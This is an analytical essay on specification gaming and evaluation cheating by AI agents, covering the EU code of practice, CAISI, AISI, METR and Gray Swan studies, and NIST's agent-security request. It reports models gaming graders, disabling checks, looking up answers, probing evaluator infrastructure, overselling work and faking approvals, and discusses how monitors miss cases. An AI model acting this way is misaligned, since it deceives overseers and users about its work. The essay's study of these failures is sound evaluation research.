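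The same concern appears in several other places. Testing teams need the budget to find software bugs and refusals that might lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as under-elicitation. The glossary's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it. None of these passages mentions artificially raised estimates, which gaming usually produces.

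Samwald and colleagues were right to worry more about sandbagging than about gaming in the many tests that measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. If a score understates a model's ability, the developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If it overstates that ability, the developer will probably add unnecessary safeguards, which is expensive but safe.

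The argument fails when a high score is supposed to show that the model is safe. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test whether their safety measures work. Suppose they train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and an automatic grader counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. The model learns to apologize and then provide the information anyway, so its safety score rises even as it becomes more dangerous.

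| What the test measures | Effect of sandbagging | Effect of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability | The model looks safer than it is | The model looks more dangerous than it is |
| Whether a safeguard works | The safeguard looks weaker than it is | The model looks safer than it is |

An inflated capability score can also do harm later, through an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer". A new model can qualify if it scores no higher than an approved reference model on the relevant benchmarks. Suppose the reference model scored 60 out of 100 but gained 15 of those points by exploiting the tests. A new model that scored 58 without exploiting them would pass this comparison despite being 13 points more capable. If it also met the other conditions, it could avoid testing by independent outside evaluators.

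Those other conditions provide some protection. Signatories must foresee no materially different risk scenario for the new model and know of no differences that would materially increase the risk. They must also leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors. But a developer who thinks the old score was genuine has no particular reason to leave a 13-point margin.

### Whether internal validity closes the gap

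Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, which the glossary defines as results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. The definition covers errors in either direction, so a score inflated by gaming should fail it. Some methods the glossary lists, such as keeping test questions out of the training data, are clearly meant to prevent inflated scores.

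The choice of method can make a large difference. For example, a model might solve 100 of 200 programming tasks properly and pass another 40 by altering the program that checks its answers. It would score 70 per cent, although its real success rate would be 50 per cent.

The glossary's list includes large samples and tests of statistical significance, but neither would reveal the problem. With 200 tasks, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which gives a range of 64 to 76 per cent. With 2,000 tasks and the same behaviour, the range narrows to between 68 and 72 per cent, which makes people more confident in a number that is still wrong.

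Another method on the list, rerunning the evaluation in a different environment, could work very well. If the testers put the checking program where the model can't alter it, the score should fall toward 50 per cent. But if they change only the wording of the instructions, the model may keep altering the checker and score 70 per cent again.

Inspecting trajectories in detail is the most direct method, because the record would show the model opening and changing the checker. The glossary also mentions techniques for measuring or reducing a model's capability to evade oversight, and legible reasoning traces, which would help a reviewer see why the model made the change if the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing.

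The chapter also says that evaluation teams should have enough time and adequate access to the model, including its chains of thought (its written reasoning) where appropriate. It suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Signatories should tell the AI Office if a model's reasoning has become harder for people to read. They must also describe the limitations of their safety measures. The chapter gives the example of training on bad behaviour that makes future instances harder to identify.

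However, the glossary says that signatories "may" show internal validity by such methods. Their results must be valid, but they can choose how to demonstrate this, and inspecting trajectories is optional. A developer could report a large sample and a narrow margin of error without reading any records, and might sincerely believe that this was enough. Official definitions of cheating, which reviewers could have used to decide what to look for, began to appear only in December 2025.

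The AI Office can also find gaming itself, because signatories must give it at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the example, where the model gamed 20 per cent of the tasks, five complete records would include at least one gamed run about two times out of three. If the model gamed only 2 per cent, the chance would be about one in ten, and the Office would need roughly 150 records for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, but it would need a reason to suspect that five were not enough.

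Internal validity therefore closes the gap in the wording. An AI Office official who found the altered checker could reasonably say that the evaluation did not comply. But whether anyone finds it depends on a choice that the chapter leaves to the developer. The code's drafters recommended that the Office issue continuing guidance on how to comply as new developments arise, and that guidance could easily say explicitly that trajectories should be inspected for any test that an agent could alter.

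Even then, the requirement would not cover the "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories can run between full assessments, which need not meet the standards in Appendix 3. These evaluations help determine when a fuller assessment is necessary, so one that the model has learned to game could delay that assessment.

### Gaming too small to be systemic

All of these duties concern systemic risks, so they leave out much of the specification gaming that users are likely to encounter. Under Appendix 1.2, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Specification gaming does not easily meet the first criterion, because far less advanced systems, such as the agent that played CoastRunners, have also done it.

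The significant impact requirement is harder to apply. Suppose developers give a popular coding model a million tasks a day, and in 2 per cent of them it makes a test pass without fixing the fault. Each hidden fault costs €50 to find and repair. No single case would interest a regulator, but together the 20,000 faults cost €1 million a day.

A signatory could treat this as a systemic risk. The four specified risks are a minimum, and signatories must also consider other possible risks, including major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure or economic security. Software faults that spread through thousands of companies might qualify, but only if someone considers their combined effect. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk they have identified, and a team that considers one failed repair at a time will rate the harm as likely but trivial and focus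 on cyberattacks instead.

The high-risk rules may not fill this gap. Writing code is not in itself a use listed in Annex III, so Articles 9 and 15 may never apply to a general coding assistant. The duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 would not normally cover a €50 repair either.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, which comments on the code's third draft on behalf of a company that hosts open AI models, criticized the selection of systemic risks and called for companies to focus on more immediate concerns. A list built around everyday failures would probably have covered specification gaming sooner, but it would also have drawn a small AI Office into a vast number of ordinary software complaints. The drafters, who wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, had reason to concentrate on rare and severe harm. Customers can refuse to pay for bad code, but only if they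 discover that the tests passed for the wrong reason.

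## From December 2025: evaluators define cheating as a fault in measurement

The EU's code required valid test results but left developers to decide whether to look for gaming. Five months after the code was published, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models, described what to look for. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defined evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement".

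Cheating in this sense is specification gaming with the evaluator in the designer's place and the automatic grader's score as the proxy. NIST explains in the background to the study that a solution can count as cheating even if it broke no stated rule and the model didn't realize anything was wrong. This makes the definition easier to apply than one based on deceit, because evaluators know what their test was for but can't easily find out what a model understood.

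### Contaminated solutions and gamed graders

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two types. In the first, solution contamination, the agent gets information that it would not have in the situation the test imitates. Cybench, one of the benchmarks they examined, consists of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a contestant has to break into or analyse software to find a secret string, the flag. Human competitors have posted solutions to many of these challenges online. GPT-5 downloaded one of those solutions, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and submitted the result. In SWE-bench Verified, agents have to fix old bugs in real open-source software, so later versions of the software already contain the fixes. OpenAI's o3 looked up a later version and read it.

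In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a particular CVE, a publicly catalogued software vulnerability, on a target server. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was supposed to fix a fault that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead.

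| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Logs with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up flags and solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the CVE | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

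The low figures for SWE-bench Verified combine results from models that behaved differently. CAISI's published charts cover five models, each with one attempt at 498 tasks, or 2,490 logs in all. Both cases of reading later code came from o3, and all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini. That means o4-mini gamed the grader successfully in 1 per cent of its attempts, five times the pooled rate, while CAISI found no successful cheating by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few of the 15 tasks, so the 4.8 per cent probably reflects those tasks as much as the models.

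The table leaves out failed attempts, which were much more common. Every model guessed at the flag in at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the tests before grading.

### How CAISI reviewed the transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so language models read them first. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewing model received a transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known tricks for that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. For each trick it detected, the model returned a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases in which the average confidence across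 several reviewing models was at least 5.

Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but it can hide a real case. If three reviewers gave scores of 9, 3 and 2, the average would be 4.7 and the case would not be counted, even though one reviewer was almost certain. People checked every successful case in the study, so false alarms should be rare. But nobody searched exhaustively for cases the reviewers missed, so the rates are lower bounds.

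Reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI told them the intended solution. Without it, they flagged honest solutions as cheating, particularly in capture-the-flag challenges, whose designers hide flags in many different ways.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* makes three main recommendations. Evaluators should review transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help. They should close loopholes and state the rules clearly in the prompt. Benchmark developers should document what an agent may use, such as the internet, so that different evaluators run the same test.

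CAISI applied this advice to itself. It decided to run coding tests entirely offline, and to let agents in cyber tests install software packages and visit approved sites. It also found that its Cybench prompt had never told models not to look up the answers. The case for common documentation came from CAISI's discovery that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this by reading their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not make clear which setup was right.

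### What reached NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. CAISI announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments by 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results.

At least one recommendation from the cheating study has a clear counterpart in the NIST draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) endorses the draft's "emerging practice" of releasing transcripts, which CAISI had also encouraged. The comment describes two other practices that overlap with the study: documenting an evaluation's settings, which would have revealed the difference in internet access, and debugging evaluations, which could include finding and closing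 loopholes.

The match is incomplete, however, because releasing transcripts lets outsiders look for cheating but doesn't require the evaluator to look first. Neither the announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions cheating, so neither shows that the draft tells evaluators to search for it. The Princeton researchers wanted transcript release to become a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety and compliance with rules, as well as a way to reproduce results.

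The draft's wording also matters outside the United States. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published its own best practices in July, but they don't cover agent evaluations. For questions such as how to isolate an agent from other systems, they refer evaluators to AI 800-2 and a few other documents.

### The UK institute counts attempts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that an agent takes to reach its goal by a shortcut. AISI examined cyber tests in which models had to find flags in simulated environments. AISI did not prompt any of the five models to cheat, but all of them tried to.

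The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the count for GPT-5.4, and the other counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating, out of 475 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
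| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 2.5 to 3 percentage points, or more if many of the runs repeat the same tasks. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is therefore probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

Common tactics included searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking systems other than the target. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an external service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a later UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorized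 actions online.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it suspects that training methods matter more. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had earlier found that more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. The two findings may be compatible, because a strong model has less need to cheat on a test it can pass honestly but loses that advantage when the test is impossible.

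AISI used a language model as a monitor, which read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled any cheating. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, meaning honest runs labelled as cheating. It also tested the monitor on cases that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. The analysis doesn't state either error rate, although both affect how to read the results. If the monitor catches a share s of cheating runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, an observed rate r implies a true rate of

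(r − f) / (s − f).

If the monitor catches 80 per cent of cheating and never flags an honest run, GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate of 12.6 per cent implies a true rate of 15.8 per cent. If it catches the same share but also flags 5 per cent of honest runs, the true rate is 10.1 per cent. AISI says its figures are lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases, but that follows only if false positives are rare enough. CAISI's lower bounds are better supported because people confirmed each case.

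Asking the models about their actions could not replace the monitor, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, since they often admitted the action but said it was allowed.

The models' written reasoning was not reliable evidence either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning trace in 87 per cent of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorized action in 40 per cent. Opus 4.7 itself determines how much it writes before each action, so a missing trace is not evidence that it was hiding something. In other cases, a model's reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action.

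AISI also has people review transcripts for its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. That is reassuring about the tricks reviewers know how to recognize, but AISI would report the same thing if a model had disguised its cheating successfully.

### Three actions under two definitions

CAISI asks whether cheating spoiled the measurement, while AISI asks whether the agent exceeded the limits it was given. Under the old prompt for CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, an agent could spoil the measurement while staying within its limits. The prompt told agents to use only the information, files and machines they had been given, and not to look up public exploits or further details of the vulnerability. It did not say they had to use the vulnerability to produce the required effect.

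Suppose three agents work under that prompt. The first crashes the target server with random data. The second downloads the target software's source code, studies it, and exploits the right vulnerability. The third searches for a published exploit, finds nothing useful, and solves the task by itself.

| Action | CAISI: was the measurement subverted? | AISI: was the action out of scope or forbidden? |
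|---|---|---|
| Crashes the server with random data | Yes, because the agent never showed the skill under test | Probably not, because the server was a permitted target and no rule excluded the method |
| Downloads the source code and exploits the right vulnerability | No, because human researchers often work this way | Yes, because the prompt limited agents to what they had been given |
| Searches for an exploit in vain, then solves the task honestly | No, because the success is genuine | Yes, because the prompt forbade the search |

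An AISI reviewer could argue that any attack except the intended one is out of scope, which would change the first answer. But that argument depends on what the evaluator intended, much as CAISI's definition does.

Clearer rules remove part of the disagreement. CAISI's new prompt requires agents to exploit the specified vulnerability and allows them to download the source code, so both definitions would now treat the first action as cheating and the second as legitimate. The definitions still give different results for the third action, the search. It remains forbidden, and AISI would count it as cheating even though it had no effect on the score.

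For enforcement, CAISI suggests that if agents break rules often, a language model could check each run for violations and automatically mark offenders as failures. This would make the measurement less accurate, because the third agent would fail despite having the skill under test. An evaluator could avoid this by recording the violation and the result separately.

The measured rate of cheating can depend on how evaluators count it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks for the security company Dreadnode. The models could search the web, and no rule barred them from using it to find answers. On average they passed 41.5 per cent of tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without any sign of cheating. The difference is 15.4 per cent of all attempts, or 37.1 per cent of the passes. When Kouremetis included failed attempts, models had cheated or tried to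 in 33.0 per cent of tasks.

So the same runs support a cheating rate of 15.4, 33.0 or 37.1 per cent. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1 per cent with the 0.3 per cent that CAISI found on Cybench, but CAISI's figure is a share of all logs, so the closest comparison is with the 15.4 per cent, which is still about 50 times as high. Newer models and dedicated search tools may explain some of the gap. Kouremetis also counted any pass that contained cheating, whereas CAISI counted only cheating that produced the solution. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

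### METR gets three answers for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in its tests than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR's definition of cheating combines the two approaches, counting both exploits of bugs in the test environment and strategies that the task disallows. Some of the model's submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

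METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheated runs. METR usually counts them as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks to give reliable measurements. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because some of the most informative long tasks had no runs left.

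Any way of scoring cheated runs depends on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluator drops those runs. The first figure is right only if the model couldn't have solved any of the 8 honestly, and the second only if it could have solved them all. The third is right only if the model would have done as well on those 8 as on the other 12, but it may have cheated on them because they were harder.

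The evaluator would have to close the loopholes and rerun the 8 tasks to find the true figure. METR did not regard any of its three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far more capable than its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. These conclusions may well be right, but METR's own test provided little evidence for them.

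Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer who wants to know what work a model will do properly. It is less cautious for a safety decision, because it gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do. In a cyber test, the cheating may itself demonstrate the dangerous ability. If a model breaks out of its test environment to steal a flag, an assessor who keeps only the corrected score loses the evidence that it can break out.

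### Gray Swan's rates for ordinary tasks

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with a reward hacking benchmark. It reports how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios, and lists the benchmark under loss of control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for the 20 models.

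GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences among the lowest rates could be due to chance, but chance can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

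Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Under AISI's definition, this is cheating if the other team's files were out of scope. CAISI's definition fits poorly because the scenario tests whether agents do such things, so the deletion is a valid result.

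| Evaluator | What counts as cheating | How it enters the result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A success that subverts the measurement | Share of all logs |
| AISI | An attempt that is out of scope or against the rules | Share of all runs |
| METR | Exploiting bugs in the environment or using disallowed strategies | Changes the capability score |
| Kouremetis | Looking up answers or probing the test infrastructure | Share of passes, or of all tasks |
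| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, defeating the goal or crossing a boundary | Share of runs, averaged over scenarios |

AISI's figure of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol aren't directly comparable. AISI gave its agents hacking tasks, while Gray Swan gave its agents ordinary work, and the two organizations differed on what counted as cheating. OpenAI may have made real progress in the five months between the two models, but these figures can't show how much.

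METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect something worse. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A low rate is therefore better evidence of good behaviour when the evaluator also shows that its detector catches subtle cases, for instance by planting some.

### Runs that influence each other

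All these rates treat each run as a separate event, but runs are not separate when agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent cheated if they saw that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

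Testing agents individually could therefore give a cheating rate of 2 per cent for a model that cheats far more often in a team. If other agents had already read the cheated runs, discarding those runs afterward would not correct the remaining results. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, as 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

### Gaming where nobody scores a test

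If evaluators treat gaming as a measurement fault, their task is clear. They have to restore the score's validity, which they can do without changing the model. If CAISI takes its coding tests offline, o3 can no longer read the repaired code and its score becomes more accurate, but a customer who gives o3 internet access gets the same model as before.

NIST's background to the CAISI study acknowledges this limit, describing models' willingness to violate the spirit of users' instructions as a "separate and important issue" for real-world use. Suppose a shop receives a complaint about one order and asks a coding agent to correct the error in its tax calculations, but the agent only adds a special rule for that order. The shop's tests pass, but the tax on all other orders is still wrong. CAISI's definition doesn't apply because nobody was measuring the agent's ability. AISI's definition can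 apply outside tests, but it doesn't cover this case because the shop hadn't forbidden special rules.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret than test results. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines real coding sessions for two behaviours: "overselling", where an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better verified than it is, and weakening the review of its work. Some agents falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their changes. According to the study, its rates should not be compared between models, because each model's sessions were a different, non-random selection.

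*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as metric spoofing and 45 as test tampering, and a report can have several labels. The reports are unverified and can't be used to calculate a rate, because the total number of sessions is unknown. This kind of collection also probably undercounts the gaming that is hardest to notice, because it depends on users noticing.

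NIST (2025) suggests that transcript review and the monitoring of deployed systems could inform each other. A monitor could flag an agent that disables a test or invents an approval. But CAISI's reviewers were most reliable when they knew the intended solution, and the shop can't give a monitor that solution because it is using the agent to find one.

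## January to June 2026: the US standards body files gaming under security

A month after CAISI described cheating as a fault in measurement, it listed specification gaming among the security risks of AI agents. The list appeared on 8 January 2026 in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which asked developers, deployers and security researchers how they protect agents. The request imposes no duties, but NIST said the answers might inform its evaluations and technical guidelines, so the request's description of the risks could affect what assessors later look for.

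### Three risks, one without an attacker

The request concentrates on risks from the model inside an agent and leaves out weaknesses that agents share with ordinary software, such as faulty login systems. It lists three risks. An attacker may feed the model harmful data, during training or afterwards. Someone may have built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An uncompromised model "may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity". NIST's example is a model that exhibits specification gaming or otherwise pursues misaligned objectives.

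Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see information. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it, and availability means that people can use a system when they need it. Evaluators had seen, or would soon see, gaming that bears on all three. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code (confidentiality), o4-mini disabled a check (integrity), and GPT-4o crashed a server (availability). The code extraction and the server crash would alarm any security team if they happened on a company's live network.

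However, the boat in the lagoon threatened none of the three properties, and a hiring program that recognizes one agency's CV template doesn't threaten them either. The third risk therefore covers gaming only when it endangers information or systems.

The rest of the request gave commenters little reason to say much about gaming. Its opening summary mentions hijacking, backdoors and "other exploits". None of its questions names specification gaming, and its one example of a control on the model itself is resistance to prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into the text a model reads. Four days later, NIST's announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, was somewhat plainer. It described the third risk as models harming security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

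The trade publication MeriTalk described the request as part of a Trump administration push to shift NIST's AI work from existential risk toward security and measurement. Classifying specification gaming as a security issue may have helped keep it on the agenda.

### A taxonomy built around the attacker

NIST's existing vocabulary for attacks on AI did not cover the third risk. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as AI 100-2e2025, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also defines the security properties in terms of the attacker. For systems that generate text or images, an integrity violation is an attack that forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker.

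The first half of that definition describes specification gaming rather well, but the second half excludes it because no adversary's objective is involved. An assessor classifying the CoastRunners boat under the taxonomy would have to leave the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge blank. Vassilev and colleagues put design flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use" beyond the report's scope. Their index lists "Misaligned Outputs" under integrity violations, but the entries in that index are attacks.

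The January request focuses on what happened to the information or the system, regardless of who caused it. A hospital that has lost its patient records must restore them whether a criminal deleted them or an AI agent did so to save on storage, and the same backups help in both cases. Security staff also have incident teams, budgets and the authority to disconnect systems, which the data scientists responsible for reward hacking under Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy often lacked.

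NIST has not made this change in the taxonomy itself. In November 2026, it released a draft successor (NIST, 2026) that focuses on agents but still organizes its material by attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. The comment period for the draft closes on 18 December.

### What the commenters took up

More than 930 organizations and individuals responded by the deadline in March, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counted over 80 substantive comments and drew ten conclusions from them. Commenters agreed most on the danger of indirect prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in a web page or document that the agent reads while working. None of the conclusions is about specification gaming. The closest is a remark in the tenth that Anthropic and Microsoft think the official definition of an incident doesn't fit an authorized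 agent that causes harm.

NIST published its own summary in May as AI 800-5. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. Two of its five authors, Hamin and Edelman, had also written CAISI's study of cheating. The summary's abstract does not separate threats posed by attackers from those posed by uncompromised models, so the reported agreement doesn't show how many commenters had gaming in mind.

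The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing documents. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and others wanted additions for agents to documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. TechNet, a technology trade group, and two banking associations asked for much the same. This is sensible for companies that already train staff and plan audits around those documents, but controls written to decide who may do what will do little to address gaming by an agent that stays within its permissions.

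*FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the large AI developers support, shows how easily the third risk can turn back into the first. Its list of four concerns starts with "rogue action", which it describes as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour. That description would cover gaming, but the only cause the response discusses is prompt injection. FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, likewise began with backdoors and Chinese state-sponsored hackers.

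Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but its own filing took the opposite position. Anthropic (2026) argued that NIST's documents are based on the assumption that harm comes from an outside attacker or from a person misusing the system, and so have no category for a working agent that does harm within its permissions. One of its examples is an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another is an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters, reading only documents it is allowed to read.

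Anthropic supported the claim with a survey of NIST's publications. The guidance on misuse excludes accidental harm in a footnote, and all seven sample incidents in SP 800-61, the guide to incident response, begin with "an attacker". The April 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile, which is general risk guidance, had named a risk close to specification gaming, "misalignment or mis-specification of goals". The final version in July left it out, 18 months before the term "specification gaming" appeared in a request about security.

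The gap in the documents is real, but Anthropic is too kind to developers when it calls these cases failures "where nothing malfunctioned". That may be true of the agent at the time it acted. However, if training rewarded the agent for getting around obstacles, the reward was already faulty, and the developer is the one who can correct it. Anthropic asks NIST for a shared vocabulary rather than a precise test, because whether a path was resourceful or unwanted often depends on context.

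Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also addressed the third risk, and correctly predicted that most commenters would concentrate on the other two. The Princeton team had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They argue that an agent can be a threat without being misaligned, because it may behave differently each time. For example, an airline's agent might approve only three of five identical refund requests, which would mean it was applying the company's policy at random.

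They propose measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they take from aviation, nuclear power and other safety engineering. I doubt that the first three would expose much gaming. An agent that exploits the same loophole every time is consistent, it may be robust to rewording, and if it predicts that it will pass, it will be right. The safety measure includes violations of stated constraints, so it would catch gaming that breaks one of them.

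### The lists that testers carry

Many commenters cited industry lists, which testers often consult before any official document. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, so an agent that games its task does not fit easily into it. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for ATLAS to be extended, according to the Technology Policy Institute.

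The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a nonprofit that works on software security, lists the hijacking of an agent's goal first and "rogue agents" tenth. Gaming fits better under the tenth entry, because the agent isn't made to serve someone else's goal but goes wrong by itself, by following its owner's stated goal too literally.

Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of agent failures separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It classifies failures by effect, whereas the 2019 taxonomy classified them by intent. Classifying by effect suits gaming better because an assessor can see that files are missing without deciding whether anyone intended it. Gaming that only produces poor work is harder to place in either category.

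### Four tests in a cold store

The difference between a security assessment and a search for gaming is easiest to see when the agent has permission for everything it does. In an invented example, a food distributor puts an agent in charge of the temperature log for a cold store with six sensors. The agent makes 12 checks a day, each time choosing a sensor and logging its reading. The company has told it to keep as many checks as possible at or below 5°C. Five sensors read 4°C, and the sixth, beside a door that no longer shuts properly, reads 8°C.

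An agent that takes the sensors in turn reads each one twice and scores 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent. It can raise this to 100 per cent by changing the sixth sensor's two readings from 8°C to 4°C, entering an invented 4°C without reading that sensor, or reading only the other five and recording what they show.

A security assessor would probably start with permissions. The NIST request mentions the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access it needs. This helps against gaming. If the sensors write their own readings to the log and the agent can't edit it, the agent can't change or invent readings. It can still avoid the sixth sensor, because choosing sensors is its job.

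The next defence is isolation, which limits what an agent can reach if something goes wrong. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a filing from the Center for a New American Security, lists it among ten factors in an agent's security profile. Isolation is a good defence against an agent that leaves its test environment to find the answers, as one model tried to do at the UK's AI Security Institute. But the agent in the cold store has no reason to leave, because everything it needs for a perfect score is inside.

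Logging is more promising, because a complete record would show 12 readings in a day and none from the sixth sensor, and anyone who counted by sensor would notice. But security staff usually search logs for other things. Anthropic points out that the detection advice in SP 800-61 focuses on unauthorized access, stolen credentials and odd network traffic, and the cold store has none of these.
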